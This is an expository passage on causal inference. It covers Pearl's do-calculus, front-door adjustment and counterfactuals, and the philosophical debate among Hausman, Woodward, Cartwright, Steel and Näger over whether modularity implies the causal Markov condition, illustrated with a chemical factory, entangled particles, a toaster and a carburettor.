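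Pearl's example of smoking and lung cancer shows the rules at work. Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that an unobserved gene may cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Back-door adjustment is impossible because nobody has measured the gene. The calculation begins by splitting the effect according to the amount of tar:

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(tar | do(smoking)) × P(cancer | tar, do(smoking))

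Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(tar | smoking). For the other factor, rule 2 replaces "tar" with "do(tar)", and rule 3 then removes "do(smoking)", because smoking has no further effect once someone has fixed the tar. This leaves P(cancer | do(tar)), which researchers can compute by adjusting for smoking, since smoking blocks the path from tar back to the gene. The result contains only quantities that they can estimate by observation:

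P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(tar | smoking) × [Σ P(cancer | tar, smoking′) × P(smoking′)]

The inner sum runs over all levels of smoking in the population. This method, known as front-door adjustment, can handle a hidden common cause, but like back-door adjustment, it depends on modularity. If people forced to smoke inhaled less deeply than voluntary smokers, P(tar | smoking) would be wrong for them, and no one could detect this from the data on voluntary smokers.

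In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every effect that a graph and observational data determine. Later work, which Wang and colleagues date to 2006, showed that they are. This result assumes a causal DAG model, which includes modularity, so it offers no guarantee for systems that are not modular.

### Joint interventions

Modularity has to hold for every combination of interventions, including those nobody has tried. Suppose two drugs both lower blood pressure, and trials have confirmed the predictions for each drug alone. A hospital then prescribes both to everyone. Truncated factorization deletes the factors for both drugs and keeps P(blood pressure | both drugs), estimated from patients who already took both. If patients with two new prescriptions start to mix up their doses, the prediction for the combination will be wrong, even though both single-drug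 predictions were right.

The pairwise definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use has a similar gap. They have to add a separate condition that if two interventions each have no direct effect on a variable, the two together have none either. They remark that this can seem to hold automatically.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already turned out one way. Suppose that a severely ill patient went without treatment and did not recover. Would this patient have recovered with it? Pearl answers in three steps, which the structural equations for the hospital can illustrate:

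1. Abduction: update the error terms in the light of what happened. An untreated severe patient recovers if U₃ is below 0.3. This one did not, so U₃ lies between 0.3 and 1.
2. Action: replace the equation for treatment with X = 1.
3. Prediction: solve the new equations. With treatment, the patient recovers if U₃ is below 0.5, and the probability of this is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

The second step assumes modularity in the same way an ordinary intervention does. The exercise course does nothing for anyone ordered to take it, so the right answer in that case is zero. The procedure also uses the patient's actual value of U₃ in the counterfactual case, so it assumes that the treatment would not have changed the patient's other circumstances.

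Even if modularity holds, the recovery rates do not determine the answer to the counterfactual question. If severe patients with treatment recover when U₃ is *above* 0.5, their recovery rate is still 0.5 and every prediction about interventions stays the same, but the answer rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Pearl's chapter makes this point with a trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. The treatment could affect nobody, or it could kill half of the patients and save the other half.

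For this reason Pearl uses structural equations for counterfactuals, and causal Bayesian networks only for predictions and interventions. Probabilities that mix observations with interventions are easy to miscalculate in a causal Bayesian network. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites a 2023 result by Beckers that a method Pearl gave in 2000 for calculating such probabilities is incorrect.

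### Hard and soft interventions

The interventions so far have been hard, meaning they fix a variable at a value. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without fixing its value. Pearl's example is a policy of turning the sprinkler off if it rains. This policy adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler and replaces the sprinkler's old factor with one that depends on both season and rain. The 1995 paper also considers policies that assign a treatment at random, with probabilities that depend on other variables.

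In the hospital, suppose that an information campaign raises the share of mild patients who choose treatment from 20% to 60% and has no effect on severe patients. One replaces P(x | z) with the new rates and keeps the other factors:

- severe patients: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46
- mild patients: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82

Overall recovery rises from 0.60 to 0.64. This prediction also assumes that P(y | x, z) stays the same, but the assumption may be easier to defend than for a hard intervention, because patients still choose for themselves after the campaign. If the treatment is the exercise course, and the new participants do the exercises as properly as the old ones, the prediction of 0.64 is right even though the prediction of 0.70 for compulsory treatment is wrong. Whether a mechanism stays the same can therefore depend on how a variable is changed. Pearl's formal definition of a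 causal Bayesian network covers only hard interventions, so applying it to a campaign or a policy requires a further assumption that the particular change leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

### Why Pearl treats mechanisms as separable

Pearl's basic reason for assuming modularity is that he takes each child and its parents in a causal graph to represent a "stable and autonomous physical mechanism", which could conceivably be changed without changing the others. In his view, causal relationships are objective constraints in the world, whereas probabilistic relationships reflect what someone knows. "Turning the sprinkler on would not affect the rain" stays true whatever we learn, and would stay true if someone installed a new sprinkler timer. But "The sprinkler and the rain are independent" is false at first, becomes true once we know the season, and becomes false again once we also see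 that the pavement is wet.

Pearl also argues that modularity makes actions easier to describe. One need only specify which mechanism an action changes and how, and the rest follows from the model. Without modularity, each of the 243 distributions for five two-valued variables would need its own description. Pearl suggests that this is how people and other planning agents can deal with new situations without retraining. He adds that when the environment changes, usually only a few mechanisms change, so one can re-estimate those and keep the others. To his knowledge, nobody had studied this advantage formally.

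Pearl also argues that explanation depends on stability. A falling barometer predicts rain but does not explain it, because the prediction fails if someone controls the air pressure around the instrument. Understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do when someone takes it apart or rearranges it, which requires relationships that survive such changes.

The arguments from economy and explanation are good reasons to look for a modular description of a system, but they are not evidence that a given set of variables provides one. The physical argument comes closer to being evidence, and it is most convincing where the mechanisms are separate pieces of equipment, like a sprinkler and a drainpipe. Pearl also applies it to markets. In his model of supply and demand, one equation describes how consumers decide what to buy and the other describes how manufacturers set prices, and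 he calls the two groups "loosely coupled". If the government fixes the price, that fixed value replaces the manufacturers' equation, while the consumers' equation stays the same.

Pearl accepts that consumers might respond to price controls by hoarding. The coefficients in the consumers' equation should then become variables, each with its own equation that includes the price. As with Lucas's example, this helps only modelers who expect the reaction.

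## The attempt to derive the causal Markov condition from modularity, 1999 to 2021

Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network lists the causal Markov condition and modularity as separate requirements. In 1999 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argued that modularity, together with a few background assumptions, implies the Markov condition. A proof would have been valuable because researchers use the Markov condition whenever they read independences off a graph, and several philosophers had doubted that it always holds.

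### Causes as handles

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, take it to be central to causation that people can use causes to change their effects, as when a doctor treats a fever with a drug rather than by cooling the thermometer. They argue that anyone who gives up the Markov condition must also give up this view.

They distinguish two properties. An equation is level invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on the variables on its right-hand side. Modularity is a property of a whole system of equations. Woodward later defined it in a chapter of Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens's collection *Nancy Cartwright’s Philosophy of Science* (2008). A system is modular if:

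- each equation holds under some range of interventions on its right-hand variables, and
- for each equation, it is possible to intervene on the left-hand variable in a way that disrupts only that equation and leaves the others unchanged.

The phrase "some range" allows for limits. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it, but only until it breaks.

The equation C = 7A + W from the first section, obtained by substituting B = 2A + U into C = A + 3B + V, shows how level invariance differs from modularity. Raising A by one unit raises C by seven, so the new equation is level invariant. But it fails when someone changes B alone, so the pair B = 2A + U and C = 7A + W is not modular. Woodward explains such cases by saying that the new equation merges two mechanisms. One of the seven units comes from A's direct influence on C, and the other six come through B.

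Woodward's criterion is that mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible in principle to change each one independently of the others. Suppose two equations give X as the only cause of both Y and Z, but every possible way of changing Y also disrupts the equation for Z. Z would then change along with Y even while X stayed the same. Hausman and Woodward concluded that such equations must be wrong or incomplete, perhaps because they omit an influence of Y on Z.

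The criterion might seem to make modularity true by definition, since anyone who finds two mechanisms that cannot be changed separately can count them as one. Woodward considers neurons that fire both when an animal grasps a peanut and when it sees another animal grasp one. If the two tasks used exactly the same neurons, he would be inclined to say that a single mechanism performs both. He challenges opponents to offer another way of counting mechanisms and explain why it should take precedence.

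### The argument in four steps

In outline, and applied to the barometer, the argument from modularity to the Markov condition is as follows:

1. Every variable has some outside cause that the graph leaves out, and that cause affects the rest of the system only through that variable. A knock on the barometer's case, for example, can move the needle but has no other route to the weather.
2. Among days with the same air pressure, differences in the needle's position must come from these outside causes. A knock therefore does the same thing as a finger on the needle, and amounts to a natural intervention.
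3. By modularity, an intervention on the needle leaves the mechanism for the weather unchanged. The needle is not a cause of the weather, so the chance of a storm stays the same.
4. Among days with the same pressure, the needle therefore carries no information about storms, as the Markov condition requires.

If the barometer needle and the weather were still correlated among days with the same air pressure, moving the needle would seem to be a way to change the weather, and the needle would count as a cause of the weather.

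Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. Modularity concerns what happens when someone sets a variable, but the Markov condition also applies to systems in which nobody intervenes. The argument gets from modularity to the Markov condition by treating ordinary fluctuations as if they were interventions.

### Cartwright's objections

Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (reprinted in Cartwright 2007), rejected most of this but accepted the claim about level invariance. In the introduction, she agrees that an equation is a true causal law if it is invariant under interventions on its right-hand variables, and she values this as a way to test causal hypotheses. She also complains that Hausman and Woodward shift between different senses of "intervention" and "invariance" without saying so.

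Cartwright denies that causal laws have to be modular. In *Modularity* (2001), she used the example of a toaster to argue that causal systems generally are not. In 2002 she added that causal equations "already have a job to do", which is to list all the causes of each effect and how much each contributes. She sees no reason why the same equations should also show what would happen if one of them stopped holding. Woodward replied that she gives no independent account of what it means for an equation to list the true causes. They would disagree, for instance, about C = 7A + W. Cartwright would count it as causally correct because she allows one causal law to be substituted into another. Woodward would not, because the equation does not show what happens when someone sets B.

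Cartwright also accuses Hausman and Woodward of confusing causation with one way of testing for it. She compares them to someone who measures length with a ruler and concludes that molecules have no size. Woodward answers that the interventions need not be feasible, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen under them. For example, Newton's mechanics predicts the tides for a Moon twice as far away, even if any physical process that could move the Moon would also disturb the tides in other ways.

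### A chemical and its by-product

In Cartwright's counterexample to the Markov condition, a factory uses a chancy process to make a chemical. The process produces either both the chemical and a pollutant or neither. The process is their common cause, and neither product causes the other.

Suppose that the process succeeds on 80% of the days when it is running. The Markov condition requires the chemical and the pollutant to be independent on those days, so the chance of getting both should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It is actually 0.8:

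| Out of 100 days with the process running | In the factory | If the two were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 80 | 64 |
| Chemical only | 0 | 16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 16 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |

Someone who knows that the process is running gives a probability of 0.8 that the chemical is produced. If they then find the pollutant in the river, they can raise this to 1. The two effects are therefore still dependent given their common cause.

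Modularity can nonetheless hold. If the factory installs a filter that destroys the pollutant on its way out, the process still yields the chemical on 80% of days. If someone removes the chemical instead, the pollutant still appears on 80% of days. The argument fails at its first step because no outside cause affects the chemical without also affecting the pollutant.

The failure also matters for prediction. If a manager orders the process to run for 100 days, truncated factorization multiplies the two separate probabilities and predicts about 16 days with the chemical and no pollutant, but there will be no such days. Modularity for each effect separately is not enough to predict how often the effects occur together.

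### The restatement of 2004

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward concede that Cartwright exposed "gaps and difficulties" in their argument. Some of her other criticisms do not persuade them, but they set aside most of the wider dispute about causation and manipulation. They reconstruct the central argument and question her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a chancy process has by-products.

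The factory's chanciness might, for instance, only reflect our ignorance. Suppose the reaction takes place exactly when the vat reaches a critical temperature, which happens on 80% of the days when the process is running. Adding temperature to the graph then solves the problem. Both substances always appear when the vat reaches that temperature and never appear otherwise, so once we know the temperature, knowing whether one substance is present doesn't help us predict the other. The counterexample works only if no such variable exists and the process is fundamentally chancy.

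Woodward notes in his chapter in Hartmann and colleagues' volume that nobody has produced an uncontroversial example of this kind from outside microphysics. He also explains that the factory is peculiar because studying the chemical and the pollutant separately would not reveal how often they appear together, even though nothing inside the process changes when it produces both and no new cause interacts with it. An engineer who studied the chemical with the pollutant suppressed, and the pollutant with the chemical suppressed, would find a success rate of 80% for each. These rates are compatible with the two appearing together on anywhere from 60 to 80 days in 100, so the engineer could not predict the true figure of 80.

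A companion paper, Hausman and Woodward's *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), argues that anyone who gives up the Markov condition must also give up two widely shared expectations. The first is that correlations do not arise without a causal connection to account for them. The second is that dependence between variables in an undisturbed system is related in a regular way to their dependence under interventions. Both expectations are reasonable in most everyday cases, but the first is so close to the Markov condition that someone who believes in Cartwright's factory has little reason to accept it.

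### Steel's criticism

The philosopher Daniel Steel also shows, in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), that the argument is invalid and that its intended conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. He traces the invalidity to two features of how Hausman and Woodward state modularity. They state it for pairs of variables and in terms of arrow-breaking interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes.

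A made-up example with three lamps shows why checking pairs of variables is not enough. Lamps A, B and C have no arrows between them, and four patterns are equally common: none lit, only A and B lit, only A and C lit, or only B and C lit. Each lamp is lit on half of all nights and each pair on a quarter, so any two lamps are independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Suppose also that switching one lamp by hand has no effect on the other two. Every pair then passes the test, but when nobody has switched a lamp by hand, anyone who sees two of them can tell whether the third is lit, because the number of lit lamps is always even. This violates the full Markov condition, which requires each lamp to be independent of the other two taken together.

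Pairwise independence also does not guarantee independence once a third variable is known. B and C are independent overall, but on nights when A is lit, exactly one of them is lit, so they are perfectly dependent given A. This matters because the Markov condition is about independence given a variable's parents.

The factory illustrates the trouble with arrow-breaking interventions. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin each day to decide whether the outflow will contain the pollutant, and adds or removes it as necessary. The pollutant and the chemical are now independent, but only because the engineer has stopped the pollutant from depending on the chance event that used to produce both. Their independence under this intervention is no evidence that they were independent before it.

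Steel shows that a reformulated version of modularity would make the argument valid. To avoid the problems above, the new version would have to cover whole sets of variables and also apply to ordinary fluctuations in a system that nobody is disturbing. For structural equations, this comes close to assuming that all the error terms are jointly independent. But given that assumption, the Markov condition follows directly for any DAG:

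1. Once the parents of a variable X are known, X depends only on its own error term.
2. The other error terms determine all of X's non-effects, including its parents.
3. X's error term is independent of all the others taken together, so once the parents are known, the non-effects carry no further information about X.

This proof does not mention interventions, and Pearl had already published the result in *Causality*. Steel doubts that the repaired argument offers substantially new insight into the basis of the Markov condition. Cartwright would reject the assumption of independent error terms in the factory example, because a single chance event determines both effects.

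### Using causes and testing for them

In a further reply in 2006, Cartwright too argued that the restated proof was invalid. She also objected that its premise is not the one Hausman and Woodward advertised. The idea that causes are handles amounts to "If X causes Y, then changing X is a way to change Y", but the proof relies on a converse, "If Y changes when someone changes X in the right way, then X causes Y". The first statement is about using causes, the second is about testing for them, and someone could accept either without the other.

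Her last objection was that causal claims can be testable in this way even if the Markov condition fails. In the factory example, filtering out the pollutant does not change how often the chemical appears, so the test correctly shows that the pollutant does not cause the chemical. A randomised experiment would also work. If the manager tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run the process, the chemical appears on 80% of the days with the process and, if it has no other source, on none of the others. This correctly measures the effect of the process on the chemical without assuming the Markov condition.

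### Entangled particles

The factory may be fictional, but some processes in quantum physics may be fundamentally random. In 2021 the philosopher Paul Näger returned to the debate with these cases. He pointed out that Hausman and Woodward had discussed them in 1999, but that philosophers had then moved on to the factory without challenging their proposals.

Physicists can prepare two electrons in an entangled state, in which quantum mechanics describes the pair jointly and does not give each electron a definite state of its own. In one such state, if they measure both spins along the same direction, one is always "up" and the other "down", and each electron is up half the time. If the results were independent given the entangled state, both electrons would be up in a quarter of cases, but this never happens. Philosophers call a common cause "interactive" if its effects remain correlated given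 that cause.

Hausman and Woodward had suggested two ways to save the Markov condition. The first was to treat the two results as a single event, on the grounds that nobody could intervene on one without affecting the other. The second was to say that a non-causal relation connects the results.

Näger rejects both. He assumes an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which the entangled state is a complete description and, when measured, collapses at random into a separate state for each electron. Each electron then has its own definite state, so he counts two events. He also finds nothing in the theory that could connect them. Ordinary forces are too slow, the electrons are no longer entangled, and the collapse breaks a connection rather than creating one. He compares the collapse to cutting a piece of twine. The lengths of the two pieces always add up to the original length, but nothing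 connects the pieces after the cut.

Näger concedes that nobody could interrupt the collapse for one electron and not the other. If the graph contains the electrons' states immediately after the collapse, modularity therefore fails along with the Markov condition, and the case is not a counterexample to the claim that modularity implies the Markov condition. Woodward had instead concluded that if nobody can interfere with one effect alone, there is no good reason to say that the system has a common cause with two distinct effects.

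As Näger points out, however, someone can move the pointer on one measuring device by hand without disturbing the other. A graph with arrows from the entangled state to the two pointers would therefore be modular, but the readings would still be correlated given the entangled state. If Näger's interpretation is right, this is a real system with the same structure as Cartwright's factory. But on a deterministic interpretation, a full description of the electrons and the devices would determine both readings, so the readings would not be correlated given that description.

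One can accept interactive common causes and still use causal graphs. Gerhard Schurz's *Interactive Causes* (2017) shows that the Markov condition entails three independent principles, and that random decay is a counterexample to one of them, the principle that common causes make their effects independent. Schurz then revises the theory to allow for interactive causes.

### The Markov condition without modularity

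The causal Markov condition does not imply modularity either, and the counterexample requires no exotic physics. In the exercise-course example from the previous section, modularity fails, but the Markov condition must hold because the graph implies no independences.

Therefore, neither condition implies the other without further assumptions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, researchers who have shown that they can change each variable separately still need a reason to rule out shared chance events.

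By 2008 Woodward himself had become less confident that modularity must hold without exception. He borrowed a comparison that the psychologist Alison Gopnik had made for the Markov condition. The human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true but occasionally produces illusions. Modularity might likewise be a reliable default in the circumstances where people typically reason about causes. He thought that if modularity failed most of the time, as Cartwright believes it does, people might well have a different idea of causation, one in which manipulation mattered less.

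## Cartwright's case that modularity often fails, 2001 to 2010

Cartwright argues in her 2001 paper *Modularity* that modularity usually fails. She also argues that causal systems differ and that a method suited to one may not suit another. Modularity is her test case because many writers, including Pearl, Hausman and Woodward, treat it as a feature of all causal systems.

### Two versions of the assumption

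Behind modularity is the idea that each effect in a system can take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. Cartwright distinguishes two ways in which this could be true:

- Replaceable laws: for each effect, another system is possible that has all the same laws except the one for that effect, which instead sets it to a chosen value.
- Separate causes: each effect in the existing system has a cause of its own, which can bring it to any value whatever its other causes are doing.

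The difference resembles the one between Wold and Strotz's deleted income equation and Haavelmo's adjustable government spending.

Cartwright attributes replaceable laws to Pearl but discusses them only briefly. In her paper she attacks separate causes, the version of modularity she has found most explicitly defended. She thinks laws arise from stable arrangements of parts and are not fundamental. A different arrangement might change one law and keep the rest, but she sees no reason why such an arrangement must always be possible. She therefore questions Pearl's assumption without showing that it is false, so her examples are worth checking against both versions.

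### Epistemic convenience

Cartwright calls a system with separate causes "epistemically convenient". Her definition covers systems of linear equations in which the causes fully determine each effect. In such a system, every equation has an error term, the error terms vary independently, and none is always zero.

If A, U and V vary independently in the equations B = 2A + U and C = A + 3B + V from the first section, an experimenter can find out how strongly B affects C by raising U by one and leaving A and V alone. B rises by one and C by three, so the strength is 3. According to a theorem Cartwright reports, if a complete set of causal hypotheses about an epistemically convenient system correctly predicts every change of this kind, all the hypotheses are correct.

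Pearl's structural equations also have error terms, but he does not use them as handles, since his interventions replace the whole equation.

### The toaster, the bomb and the sealed device

In Cartwright's toaster, heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. Cartwright says that the lever's movement causes the rack's movement, since the lever pushes the rack. But a bolt joins the lever to the rack, so nobody can move the rack without also moving the lever while the toaster is intact.

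Cartwright thinks that counting the bolt as a second cause of the rack's movement confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the reasons why the toaster works as it does. Woodward (2008), in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, replies that it makes no difference what we call the bolt, because anyone can unbolt the rack, or saw it off, and move it independently of the lever. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the result is still a toaster of the same design.

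The toaster example and the reply are compatible. An intact toaster has no separate cause for the rack, so it is not epistemically convenient. An unbolted toaster has a new law for the rack and the old law for the circuit, provided the lever still breaks the circuit when it has no rack to push. The toaster is a counterexample to the claim that each variable has a separate cause, but not to the claim that one law can be replaced while the others stay the same.

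However, it matters how someone stops the rack. A graph with arrows from lever to rack and from lever to circuit implies that the circuit will still break if someone holds the rack in place. This is right if they unbolt the rack first. If they only grip it, the lever cannot move either, and the circuit stays closed.

Cartwright's next example is a bomb that nobody can defuse. A timer sets off a detonator, and any attempt to disconnect the detonator also sets it off, so nobody can keep it from firing once the timer has run out. Another of her examples is a device whose parts work only in a vacuum. The maker has sealed it so that nobody can get through the cover to affect one step in the chain without affecting all of them.

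If every causal system must have separate causes, either nobody could build these devices or nothing inside them causes anything else. Cartwright finds both conclusions odd. Such devices do not seem impossible in the way that perpetual motion machines are. What happens inside them may look just like familiar cases of causation and pass other tests for it. For instance, one step might transfer energy to the next, or make the next step more probable when all of that step's other causes are held fixed.

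She also objects that whether C causes E would depend on how C came about. Cutting a hatch in the sealed device's cover could turn a step that caused nothing into a cause, even if nothing inside changed.

Replaceable laws are again easier to defend. An engineer could run the same mechanism without its cover in a large vacuum chamber and use a robotic arm to stop one part. But this test is evidence about the sealed device only if the parts work the same way in both setups, which nobody could check by experimenting on the sealed device alone.

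Woodward thinks a broader difference lies behind these cases. His own approach, which he associates with Galileo, is to understand a complex system by taking it apart, studying the pieces and working out how they combine. He suspects that Cartwright is drawn to a more Aristotelian picture, in which we understand the parts by how they behave in the intact whole. He asks how she would then explain the success of taking things apart. She could answer that this method works for some systems and not for others.

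Her title, however, makes the stronger claim that modularity "generally does" fail. Woodward objects that her counterexamples fall well short of showing this, even if one accepts them all. A toaster and two imaginary devices may refute a universal claim, but no one could use them to estimate how often modularity fails.

### Turning a test into a definition

Cartwright considers three reasons why people might believe that every causal system has separate causes. The first, which she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that they confuse causation with a test for it. She repeated this charge in 2002. Her students suggested that people might instead confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it useful. Cartwright herself suggests that the belief is wishful thinking, since separate causes would make many statistical and causal inferences easier.

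She replies to the first that the easy test does not require less knowledge than the alternatives. Suppose that the equation for B has no error term, so that B = 2A and only A can change B. Raising A by one raises B by two and C by seven, which is 3.5 for each unit of B. This overstates B's effect because A also affects C directly. But an experimenter who knows that the direct effect is one unit can subtract it. The remaining six units come from a rise of two in B, so B's strength is 3. The easy test requires the same kind of knowledge, because the experimenter must know that U affects C only through B, which means knowing that its side-effect is zero.

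The same reasoning applies to action. Hausman argued that people need causal knowledge because they are "actors, not just spectators". Cartwright agrees that they may need some way to influence a cause, but says it can have side-effects. Someone who wants to raise C by 14 can raise A by two, even if they cannot change only B.

Cartwright's everyday example is the medical trial. Injecting a drug may also make the patient feel cared for and hopeful, which can itself help recovery. Suppose that 30% of patients recover without treatment, 40% after a dummy injection and 60% after an injection of the drug. Injecting the drug then raises recovery by 30 percentage points, 10 from the patients' expectations and 20 from the drug. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects but cannot separate these two effects, so researchers use the dummy injection. They do not normally look for a way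 to get the drug into patients without affecting recovery by another route, so their practice is not evidence that such a way always exists.

However, the dummy injection itself changes one thing alone, because it produces the expectations without the drug. Researchers assume these expectations work as they do in patients who get the drug. Likewise, one way to discover that A adds one unit to C directly is to hold B fixed and raise A. Cartwright mentions a method of this kind, which uses data from cases where something blocks one of the routes. Her example therefore shows that researchers can measure a drug's effect without being able to change the drug alone, but not that they can do without modularity altogether.

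Woodward accepts her description of the trials but argues that their purpose is still to find out what would happen if the drug reached the bloodstream and nothing else changed, and that a dummy injection does this indirectly. Researchers could sometimes do it directly by hiding the drug in patients' food, but presumably don't because the patients would not have consented.

The two methods can give different answers. If the effects of the drug and the expectations add up, 50% of patients would recover after a hidden dose. If the drug works only in people who believe they have received it, 30% would. The trial with injections gives 40% and 60% in both cases, so its results don't show which case is true. Woodward considers this a reason to prefer the hidden dose. But for a doctor who will always tell patients what they are getting, the 20-point difference between the two injections is more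 useful.

Woodward also discusses an experiment by the neurobiologist Karl Lashley on whether the visual cortex helps blind rats to run mazes. Lashley could not destroy much of the visual cortex without damaging neighbouring areas, so he damaged different neighbouring areas in different groups, for example the hippocampus but not the auditory cortex in one group, and the reverse in another. All the groups ran the maze worse than before. Damage to the neighbouring areas is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, so the visual cortex probably plays a part. Lashley never changed the visual cortex alone, which supports Cartwright's point about method. But Woodward argues that the varied damage makes sense as an attempt to find out what would have happened if Lashley had done so.

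### Helping and disturbing factors

Hausman had another argument for separate causes. What we call "the cause" is usually only part of the complete cause, which also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances. He thought that even if two effects share the part we name, they will not share all the rest. In the toaster, for example, a melted contact could keep the circuit closed without affecting the rack.

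Cartwright finds this promising for disturbances, because most effects that people model are well separated in space and time. But a disturbance often destroys the relation between cause and effect, whereas a separate cause would have to work alongside the other causes, adding or subtracting enough to produce each possible value. Breaking the bolt, for example, stops the lever from moving the rack but cannot move the rack one centimetre further.

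Disturbances do more to support replaceable laws, since breaking the bolt disconnects the rack from its usual cause, as one of Pearl's interventions would.

The bolt is also the obvious helping factor in the toaster. Cartwright denies that it is a cause, and she also asks what its probability distribution could be, since epistemic convenience requires the helping factors to vary independently. Every toaster that meets the design has its bolt in place, so nothing varies if we consider only those. Some bolts will be loose or missing among all the toasters a factory makes, but the faults may not be independent. A careless worker might fit both the bolt and the sensor badly.

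Even if there is enough independent variation, it may not cover the full range of values, and an equation that holds over part of the range could fail elsewhere. Cartwright adds that writers often use the error terms to stand for all the unknown influences on a variable. An experimenter cannot use an influence to manipulate the variable without knowing what that influence is.

### Do counterfactuals need modularity?

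At a seminar in San Diego in March 2000, Pearl argued that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without modularity. With the toaster, for example, one can ask whether the circuit would still have broken if the rack had not moved. One answer is no, because the rack would have stayed still only if the lever had. Under Pearl's method, the answer is yes, because the method replaces the rack's equation and leaves the lever's movement as it was.

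Cartwright replies that any rule that always gives a yes or a no removes the ambiguity. If the rule is that a variable changes only through its actual causes, for example, the first answer is correct. She considers this reading reasonable for some purposes, and notes that people seem to understand counterfactuals about systems that are not obviously modular.

The first answer would mislead anyone who used it to infer causes, because the rack's movement does not break the circuit. Pearl could therefore say that his rule is the one that correctly connects counterfactuals with causation. Cartwright is willing to grant this for systems in which each effect has a separate cause. If the method gives no answer for other systems, she concludes only that a good method for one kind of system may not work for another, not that those systems have no causal laws.

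Her reply rebuts the claim that counterfactuals *must* be ambiguous without modularity. She still has no general rule for deciding which counterfactuals reveal causes, but she does not think there is one. In her view, causation is a loose cluster of different relations, and the right way to judge a causal claim depends on how someone wants to use it.

### The carburettor

The toaster paper reappeared in Cartwright's book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), which also contains an example that bears more directly on Pearl. A carburettor mixes fuel with air for an engine. Fuel reaches its chamber from a pump and through an "emulsion tube", and the shape of the chamber helps determine how much each source contributes. Several other laws of the carburettor depend on the same shape. An engineer who wants to change one of these laws must redesign the chamber, which changes the others too.

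Cartwright still counts these as different causal connections. The engineer needs all of them at once and designs the chamber so a single structure provides them. Cartwright contrasts the carburettor with a circuit diagram Pearl showed in a talk, in which each connection had its own physical mechanism. She says such a design would waste space and materials.

The toaster lacked a separate cause for the rack, whereas the carburettor's laws cannot be changed one at a time. The carburettor example therefore also challenges the assumption that laws are replaceable.

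Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers with the example of two falling objects. Their accelerations obey a₁ = g and a₂ = g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Although nobody can change g for only one object, catching the first object makes a₁ = 0 and leaves a₂ = g. The hand adds an upward force that cancels gravity's pull without changing gravity itself, much as Haavelmo's government added spending to hold income steady. In the same way, an engineer could fix the flow of fuel by fitting a flow regulator to the emulsion tube, without reshaping the chamber.

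This is a good answer to the claim that laws with a shared parameter cannot be modular. Pearl's interventions only have to override the law for a variable, and they can do this without changing the law's parameters. The hand and the regulator are, in effect, separate causes added from outside. The regulator might still affect the other laws, however, since it might change the pressure in the chamber.

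The answer does not cover every change an engineer might want to make. Making the flow of fuel respond more strongly to the flow of air, rather than fixing it at one level, is a soft intervention. If the engineer can do this only by reshaping the chamber, other laws will change too.

Pearl also uses the falling objects to answer the economist James Heckman, who had warned that shutting down one equation might affect the parameters of others. Sharing a parameter is harmless in itself, and catching an object does not change gravity. But a government that fixes a price may change how consumers behave, and the example gives no reason to think it won't.

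### Surgery on paper

Pearl also replies more generally that "surgery", his name for replacing an equation, is an operation on symbols and "does not require modularity" in the physical world. He gives the example of smoking, which he says no law or educational campaign can stop, though a government can stop cigarette advertising. Scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and can sometimes work it out from feasible experiments.

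Suppose an advertising ban reduces the share of smokers in a country from 30% to 20%, and the lifetime risk of lung cancer from 4% to 3%. If the ban affects cancer only by leading some people not to smoke, and leads nobody to start, the whole reduction in risk occurs among the 10% of people who didn't smoke because of the ban, so their average risk must have fallen by ten percentage points. This calculation gives the effect of smoking on their cancer risk, even though nobody set smoking directly.

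The calculation still depends on the mechanism behind cancer staying the same under the ban. If the remaining smokers switched to stronger cigarettes, the answer would be wrong. Pearl is therefore right that one can *define* an effect without physical modularity, but estimating it from data requires some mechanisms to be stable under the changes that actually occur.

The reply works as a defence of the definition for all four of Cartwright's devices. One can write "rack = still", "detonator = not fired" or "flow = 2" and keep the other equations, regardless of what anyone can physically do to the equipment. Pearl compares such operations to negative numbers, which do not exist in isolation but are useful in calculations.

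The drawback is that no device could then count as evidence against modularity. Surgery is also just as easy to perform on a wrong model. Suppose two engineers have seen only intact toasters. One writes "the circuit breaks if the lever moves" and the other "the circuit breaks if the rack moves". Lever and rack always move together, so both equations fit every observation. If the engineers hold the rack still on paper while the lever moves, the circuit breaks in the first model and stays closed in the second. The equations alone cannot show which model is right, so the engineers would have to look at how the parts touch, or at what happens in a toaster without the bolt.

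Woodward's example of a more distant Moon likewise involves an intervention nobody can carry out, but he concedes that critics can fairly call this sense of "possible" unclear. Some suggestions are too indefinite to qualify, such as putting Julius Caesar in charge of the United Nations forces in Korea, an example he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

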